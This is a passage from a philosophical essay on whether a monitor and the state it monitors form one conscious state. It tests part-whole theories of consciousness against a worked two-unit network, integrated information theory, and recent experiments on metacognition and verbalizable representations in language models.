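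One might reply that a state can't represent itself unless it exists, but this is true only because a state has to exist to represent anything. Williford compares the reply to "I walk, therefore I am", which he attributes to Thomas Reid. A walker must exist, but walking doesn't make him aware that he exists.

Williford concludes that a conscious episode is *acquainted* with itself. Acquaintance is a real relation, so anything a subject is acquainted with must exist. On his view, the subject is the episode itself. It appears to itself, and other things, such as colours and sounds, also appear to it. He compares the episode to a whole and the things that appear in it to its parts, but stresses that this is an analogy. His account reverses Kriegel's arrangement because the whole is aware of itself and its parts, and no part has to be aware of another.

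The argument about evidence seems to be a bigger problem for Kriegel than for Rosenthal. Ann and Cara have the same thought, but Kriegel says that only Ann is conscious. If Ann relies only on what her M\* represents, she can't tell that she isn't in Cara's position, so she can't be sure that she is conscious. Rosenthal can say that Ann and Cara are both right to think that they are having experiences, since on his view the thought is enough. Kriegel has to say either that integration gives Ann a certainty that Cara lacks, or that a person can be wrong about whether she is conscious.

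Acquaintance removes this uncertainty, but it doesn't explain how a brain state could make someone aware of that very state, which is what part-whole theorists wanted to explain. The definition of acquaintance covers only what follows if a state does this. Williford thinks his view is compatible with physicalism, on the assumption that consciousness is a complicated physical structure that exists only in its instances. He suggests that acquaintance may seem simple because consciousness knows itself only incompletely. But if acquaintance has a hidden structure, that structure could include one part that monitors another.

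## When a monitor and what it monitors form one state in an artificial network

An artificial network consists of units, each holding a number called its activation, and connections that multiply these numbers by fixed weights and pass the results on. Researchers can record or overwrite any activation and delete any connection. Disconnecting a monitor from what it monitors, while leaving both in place, may therefore take one line of code. Nobody can yet do this in a human brain, for example by disconnecting a woman's perception of a tomato from her thought about that perception. So if a part-whole theory specifies what has to join the monitored part to the monitoring part, we can ask whether a given network has it.

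Suppose a network sorts photographs of tomatoes, and some of its units carry a signal of how ripe each tomato is. Several things could count as monitoring that signal:

- An **external probe** is a program that researchers attach to the network. It computes something from the ripeness signal, but the network doesn't use the result.
- An **internal read-out** is a part of the network that responds to the signal and affects something else, such as the choice of basket, but doesn't affect the signal.
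- A **coupled monitor** is a part of the network that responds to the signal and also changes it.

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain certain information, but not that any part of the network uses it. Similarly, people can learn about past summers from a tree's rings, even though the tree doesn't use the rings as a record.

### What each proposal would require

Part-whole theorists were writing about minds, so turning their views into conditions on a network requires interpretation. The following seems reasonable:

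| Proposal | What the network must contain | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Mere sum | The activity and something that reads it | Remove the activity or the reader |
| Integration | The activity, a monitor, and a coupling that changes what the pair does | End the coupling while both stay active |
| Recruitment | Activity with a wider role because it has joined a global state | Return the activity to its narrow role |
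| Quotation | A monitoring state with the activity itself inside it | Put a copy or a pointer in its place |

The sum condition is so easy to meet that even an external probe would satisfy it. For example, a researcher's laptop that reads the ripeness signal has a sum with the network. A sum theorist could require the monitor to be inside the network, but would then have to say where the network ends.

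Recruitment doesn't require a separate monitor. The ripeness signal might at first only determine which basket the tomato goes in, and later also influence what the network writes about the tomato and what it stores. To satisfy Van Gulick's account, the global state would also have to treat the signal as its own reading, for example by relying on it less when the camera is out of focus.

Quotation is the hardest condition to meet because each layer of a network computes new numbers from those it receives. The new numbers may preserve everything the previous layer signalled, but they contain only a copy of it. A pointer, such as the address in memory where the ripeness signal is stored, doesn't contain the signal either. If a programmer changes the signal, a copy keeps the old value. A pointer leads to the new value, but it could have held the wrong address, and it would still exist if someone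 deleted the signal. A state that embeds the signal, as Coleman requires, could not pick out the wrong signal or exist without the signal it embeds.

Indirect representation adds no wiring of its own. It concerns what the monitor is about, which the connections alone may not settle.

### Two units

A network of two units is small enough to work out by hand. Let *s* be the redness of a tomato, *h* the activation of a unit that signals ripeness, and *m* the activation of a unit that monitors *h*:

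*h* = *s* + 0.5*m*

*m* = 0.9*h*

Suppose *s* is 0.4. The monitor starts at zero, so *h* is 0.4 and *m* becomes 0.36. Half of this returns to the first unit and raises *h* to 0.58, which raises *m* to 0.522. Each further increase is 45 per cent of the one before, so the values settle. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *h* = 0.4 + 0.45*h*, so *h* is 0.4 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.727, and *m* is about 0.655. If someone then cuts the feedback from the monitor, *h* falls to 0.4 and *m* to 0.36.

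The feedback changes what the pair does. If another unit puts a tomato in the ripe basket whenever *h* is above 0.5, and in the other basket otherwise, this tomato goes in the ripe basket only if there is feedback.

By Kriegel's test, the pair was a complex if it could cease to exist while both parts survived. Whether they survived the cut depends on what counts as a part. If the parts are the two units, they did. But a unit is more like a patch of brain tissue than a mental state, and the patch is still there when a perception ends. If the parts are the particular activations, 0.727 and 0.655, neither survived, so the cut doesn't show that the pair was a complex.

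We could also identify the parts by what they track. After the cut, *h* still rises with redness and *m* is still nine-tenths of *h*, so both parts seem to survive in a weaker form. This reading suits Kriegel best. But while the feedback was on, an *h* of 0.4 corresponded to a redness of only 0.22. If the rest of the network still uses *h* in the old way, it now treats the tomato as much less red than it is, and one could say that a different representation has replaced the original.

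An experimenter can avoid this problem by cutting the feedback and supplying the ripeness unit with a constant 0.327 instead. This is about what the monitor was sending it before the cut (half of 0.655). Both activations then stay the same, although the monitor no longer affects *h*. The table compares this arrangement with the others, and with a network that has no feedback but multiplies *s* by 1.818 (1 ÷ 0.55).

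| Arrangement | *h* and *m* when *s* = 0.4 | *h* when *s* = 0.6 | *h* when *s* = 0.4 and someone holds *m* at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.727 and 0.655 | 1.091 | 0.4 |
| Feedback cut | 0.4 and 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Constant signal instead of feedback | 0.727 and 0.655 | 0.927 | 0.727 |
| Stronger input, no feedback | 0.727 and 0.655 | 1.091 | 0.727 |

If the feedback made the pair a complex, the complex ends when the constant signal replaces the feedback, although no activation has changed. The difference appears only if the tomato changes or someone interferes with the monitor. This may be awkward for Kriegel, who complains that simpler theories explain consciousness by a mere disposition. He could reply that the feedback is more than a disposition, because the monitor is actually causing part of *h* at that moment, whereas the constant signal doesn't come from the monitor. That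 seems right, but it means he can't identify integration just from which activations occur.

Once the values have settled, the network in the last row behaves exactly like the one with feedback, whichever tomato it is given, yet its monitor is only a read-out. If new causal powers are supposed to be the sign of integration, we have to look at how the parts respond to interference as well as which basket the tomato ends up in.

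### Why feedback is too weak a criterion

When a microphone is too close to a loudspeaker, it picks up the sound, the loudspeaker plays it back louder, and the sound builds into a howl. Each device affects the other, but neither monitors the other in the relevant sense. Feedback is very common in electronics and in brains, so a theory on which every feedback loop is a self-representing state would imply that such states are almost everywhere.

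Our two equations don't establish which unit is the monitor. The ripeness unit responds to *m* just as *m* responds to it, and an engineer could reasonably describe *m* as an amplifier. The equations also don't show that *m* is about *h*. With the feedback on, *m* is always about 1.64 times *s*, so it carries information about both the tomato's redness and the ripeness signal. It could be just another first-order representation.

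We can test this by introducing an error into the ripeness signal. Suppose a fault adds 0.2 to *h*. Then *m* rises too, but so would any unit driven by *h*, including one that represented only the tomato. A better candidate for a monitor would compare *h* with a second estimate, perhaps from a sensor that squeezes the tomato, and reduce the influence of *h* when the two disagreed. Even this might only represent the tomato's ripeness as uncertain, as we saw with confidence ratings. But unlike *m*, it would at least respond differently to a faulty signal than to an accurate one.

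### A criterion without a monitor

Integrated information theory offers a criterion for unity that mentions neither monitoring nor representation. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, also call the relevant whole a complex, but they mean something different from Kriegel. For them, a complex is a set of units, in their current state, that is maximally irreducible. Two of their postulates matter most here:

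- **Integration**: the units must have their causes and effects within the set as a whole, in a way that doesn't reduce to what separate subsets do.
- **Exclusion**: the set must have a definite border, so that it includes exactly these units, neither fewer nor more.

Roughly, one asks how much it would matter if the set were divided. In the two-unit network with the feedback cut, *h* affects *m* but *m* does not affect *h*. A division that blocks influence from *m* to *h* therefore makes no difference, and the pair is reducible. With the feedback on, blocking influence in either direction makes a difference, so the pair passes this part of the test. It also has to be more irreducible than any set that overlaps it. The unit that selects the basket can't enlarge the complex, because it receives signals from *h* and sends none back. (This is only a qualitative sketch. An exact calculation would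 need more information about the units than the equations give.)

The theory thus distinguishes the network with feedback from the one with a stronger input, although both sort tomatoes in the same way. Tononi and Boly hold that every experience exists "for itself", but add that this doesn't imply a separate self that has the experience. They think the causal structure of a complex is enough to account for an experience. A thought about one's own perception could be part of an experience's content, but it doesn't unify the experience.

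This answers the objection that unity depends only on how we describe things, because the border of a complex is supposed to be a fact about causes and effects. But the theory applies to physical things, not programs. When a laptop runs our two equations, *h* and *m* may be numbers that the same circuits update in turn, so the loop in the equations need not be a loop between two physical parts. Tononi and Boly claim that present-day computers would not have our experiences even if they could do everything we do. A theorist who instead defines integration by what the parts do for one another could count the simulated loop as integration.

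Not everyone accepts this criterion. In *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness*, Cortese and Kawato (2024) mention severe doubts about the theory, including objections to its axioms and to changes in its assumptions.

### Networks that place bets

In 2010, Antoine Pasquali, Bert Timmermans and Axel Cleeremans described simulations in which one network performed a task and a second, something like a monitor, bet on whether the first had answered correctly. If the second network bets high on correct answers and low on mistakes, it has information about how well the first is performing that a copy of the answer would not provide.

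If the bets have no effect on the first network, the second network is at most an internal read-out. Whether it is even internal depends on whether we count one network or two, and wide individuation leaves that choice to us. A programmer could couple the monitor to the first network by making a low bet cause the first network to process its input again. To test whether this coupling mattered, she could shuffle the bets between trials. The second network would bet as often and as high as before, but its bets would no longer be matched to the answers they were about. If the two networks then made more mistakes, the coupling had been helping them avoid mistakes.

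Cortese and Kawato describe a model of the brain that includes an influence of this sort. It has many modules, each combining two processes that run in opposite directions. One quickly infers an abstract representation from the input, such as "tomato" from a photograph. The other slowly generates what the input should be like if that representation is right, and each module computes the mismatch between the two. A gating network, which they locate in the prefrontal cortex, monitors how accurate the brain's states are and selects or switches between modules.

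The gating network is a candidate for a coupled monitor because it changes what the modules do. The proposal is a model, though, not experimental evidence of such a monitor. Switching a module on or off is also a limited influence, since someone who turns a radio on and off doesn't become part of the programme. To test whether the gating network and a module are more than a controller and a device, one could record the gating signal from one run and replay it in a slightly different run, as with the constant 0.327. If the module's own representations then became less accurate, and not just less influential, the gating network would be helping to shape them.

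### Language models and their activations

A language model is a network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it computes activations layer by layer, and the last layer determines which token is likely to come next. Several recent experiments test whether such models can report or control their own activations.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, in which people see a signal from their own brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers showed Llama and Qwen models a series of sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1. To make the labels, they averaged the activations that a sentence produced in one layer and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction. After as many as 256 examples, a model had one of three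 tasks:

1. In the reporting task, it predicted the label of a new sentence.
2. In the explicit control task, it wrote a sentence to match a given label.
3. In the implicit control task, the researchers supplied the sentence, and the model had to shift its activations towards the label while processing it.

The models reported more accurately when they were given more examples. They did best when the chosen direction separated moral from immoral sentences, and worse when it had no obvious meaning. They could also shift their activations in both control tasks, but the shift was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence.

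These results don't yet show that the model reads its own activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that someone who saw kind sentences labelled 1 and cruel ones labelled 0 could continue the pattern without any access to the model's activations. They think the implicit control task has a similar weakness. The model may have been preparing a kind sentence when the researchers substituted theirs, and its activations may still have reflected its own sentence.

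Aoki and colleagues had four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn the model received a score from 0 to 100, which it was told to make as high as possible without being told what it measured. In one condition the score rose when a probe classified the activations as, for example, more positive in sentiment. In another it rose when the probe classified them as more negative, and in a third it was random. A model that controlled its activations should have moved them in opposite directions in the first two conditions. For sentiment at the middle layer, the activations drifted towards the positive in all three.

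The researchers made 120 comparisons across three data sets and five depths in each model. Half concerned the probe's output and half the model's own classification of the sentence. They found a statistically significant difference in the expected direction in 45 of the 120. But 24 of these came from the 40 comparisons on sentiment and only 8 from the 40 on truth, and every effect was small (Cohen's *d* and *h* below 0.5). In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) found small but consistent control over fixed text in three of ten models.

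Stronger control wouldn't prove that a model contained a coupled monitor, because the monitoring in these experiments is done by the researchers' probe, which reads the model's activations and returns a score as a number in the conversation. Similarly, a singer who corrects her pitch by watching an electronic tuner is relying on a monitor outside herself. Random scores break this loop, so they are the right way to test whether the feedback matters. To show that the model itself contains a monitor, researchers would have to find a component that changed with the target activity while the text and scores stayed the same. They could then freeze that component and see whether the model lost control of the activity.

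*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to showing an internal read-out. The researchers gave a model a question and asked it to predict which belief was dominant in its own activations instead of answering. They then intervened on those belief states and found a causal link between the changes and the model's reports. They call this preliminary evidence for HOT-3, an indicator of consciousness that concerns the monitoring of beliefs.

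An intervention of this kind is better evidence than a correlation, because a report based only on the question's wording shouldn't change when the wording stays the same. But changing a belief also changes how the model would answer the question, and the report might depend on that tendency without representing the belief as a belief. The experiment also shows influence in only one direction, from the belief to the report. To find a coupled monitor, one would have to alter whatever produces the report and check whether the belief changes.

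### Words a model is ready to produce

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. They wanted to find the activity that a model can put into words. For each layer, they calculated how much a small change in the activations would change the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

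*J* = the average of ∂(final activations) ÷ ∂(activations in this layer)

They used *J* to find, for each token in the model's vocabulary, a direction in which activity makes the model more likely to produce that token sooner or later. They call this tool the Jacobian lens. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment, usually no more than about 25, and the researchers call activity made up of these small combinations the J-space.

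The lens is an external probe, but the researchers also changed the activity it identified. When they told the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the activity for "Soccer" with that for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers then divided the model's representation of a concept into a component inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. The figure was 5 per cent for swapping the remainder and 88 per cent for swapping the directions found by the lens. When they held the J-space activity at its original values, swapping the remainder had no effect.

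The network itself uses the activity to produce its answer, which is good evidence of an internal read-out. But the activity for "Soccer" is about soccer. Although the experiment shows that one part of the model reads another, it doesn't show that anything represents the model as thinking about soccer.

The results also bear on recruitment. When the next word in a passage should be an adjective, the model supplied one, but the lens didn't show the word "adjective". The word did appear when the model was asked which part of speech came next. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues discuss a clearer example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. While the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello",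 but it continued the text in Spanish.

This resembles Van Gulick's driver, whose perception of a van at first only guides her steering. But it fits recruitment badly in one respect, because the activity that kept the model writing in Spanish seems to have continued undisturbed while the J-space contained "French". So the J-space had apparently gained another representation of the language, and the original activity had not taken on a wider role. To check this, researchers could wait until "Spanish" appeared in the J-space and then remove the original activity. If "Spanish" remained and the model could still name the language, the J-space contained a copy, which would satisfy neither recruitment nor quotation.

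Each layer of the model adds its results to a shared list of numbers that later layers can read, so a monitor's activity and the activity it monitored could be components of one list. This makes the architecture seem more favourable to quotation. But quotation also requires something in the network to display one component to the rest, and the experiments didn't test whether anything does.

In some tests, the J-space contained words that seem to be about the model's own processing. When researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon", but also "thinking" and "imagine". "Thinking" and "imagine" might represent the fruits as something imagined, or they might only echo the instruction. Researchers could swap "orange" for a fruit mentioned in the copied text and see whether the model still described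 the fruit as imagined. This would at least test whether the two representations were connected.

The word "damn" is a more promising candidate for a monitor. It appeared when the model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, and Dehaene and colleagues regard results like this as preliminary signs of self-monitoring. The activity seems to respond to an error in the model's own processing, as the better monitor for our tomato network would, but we don't know whether it does anything about the error. "Damn" would be part of a coupled monitor if deleting it made the forbidden thought more likely to return over the next few words, and at most a read-out if deleting it made no difference.

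In a language model, a monitor and the activity it monitors could influence each other only over several tokens. While the model processes one token, activity passes from earlier layers to later ones and doesn't come back, so a monitor in a late layer can't change the early activity it responded to. Dehaene and colleagues describe the lack of sustained recurrent activity as a key difference from the brain, but they note that successive layers can carry out successive steps of a computation and that each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next.

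Our two-unit network shows why these qualifications matter. Suppose we replace its loop with a chain of layers, each containing a ripeness unit and a monitor. Every ripeness unit receives *s* directly, along with half of the previous monitor's activation. The successive values of *h* are then 0.4, 0.58, 0.661, 0.697 and 0.714, the same as when the loop was settling. But in the chain these are the activations of five different units, all of which still exist at the end, and no monitor has changed the unit it monitors. By Tononi and Boly's criterion, the chain is reducible. A theorist of integration could say that the monitored state is the whole series and that each monitor changes how it continues. Or she could say that there are five short-lived states, each with a read-out that helps to cause the next. The numbers are the same on both descriptions, so to say whether the chain contains a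 coupled monitor, she would first need an account of when a state in a network persists.
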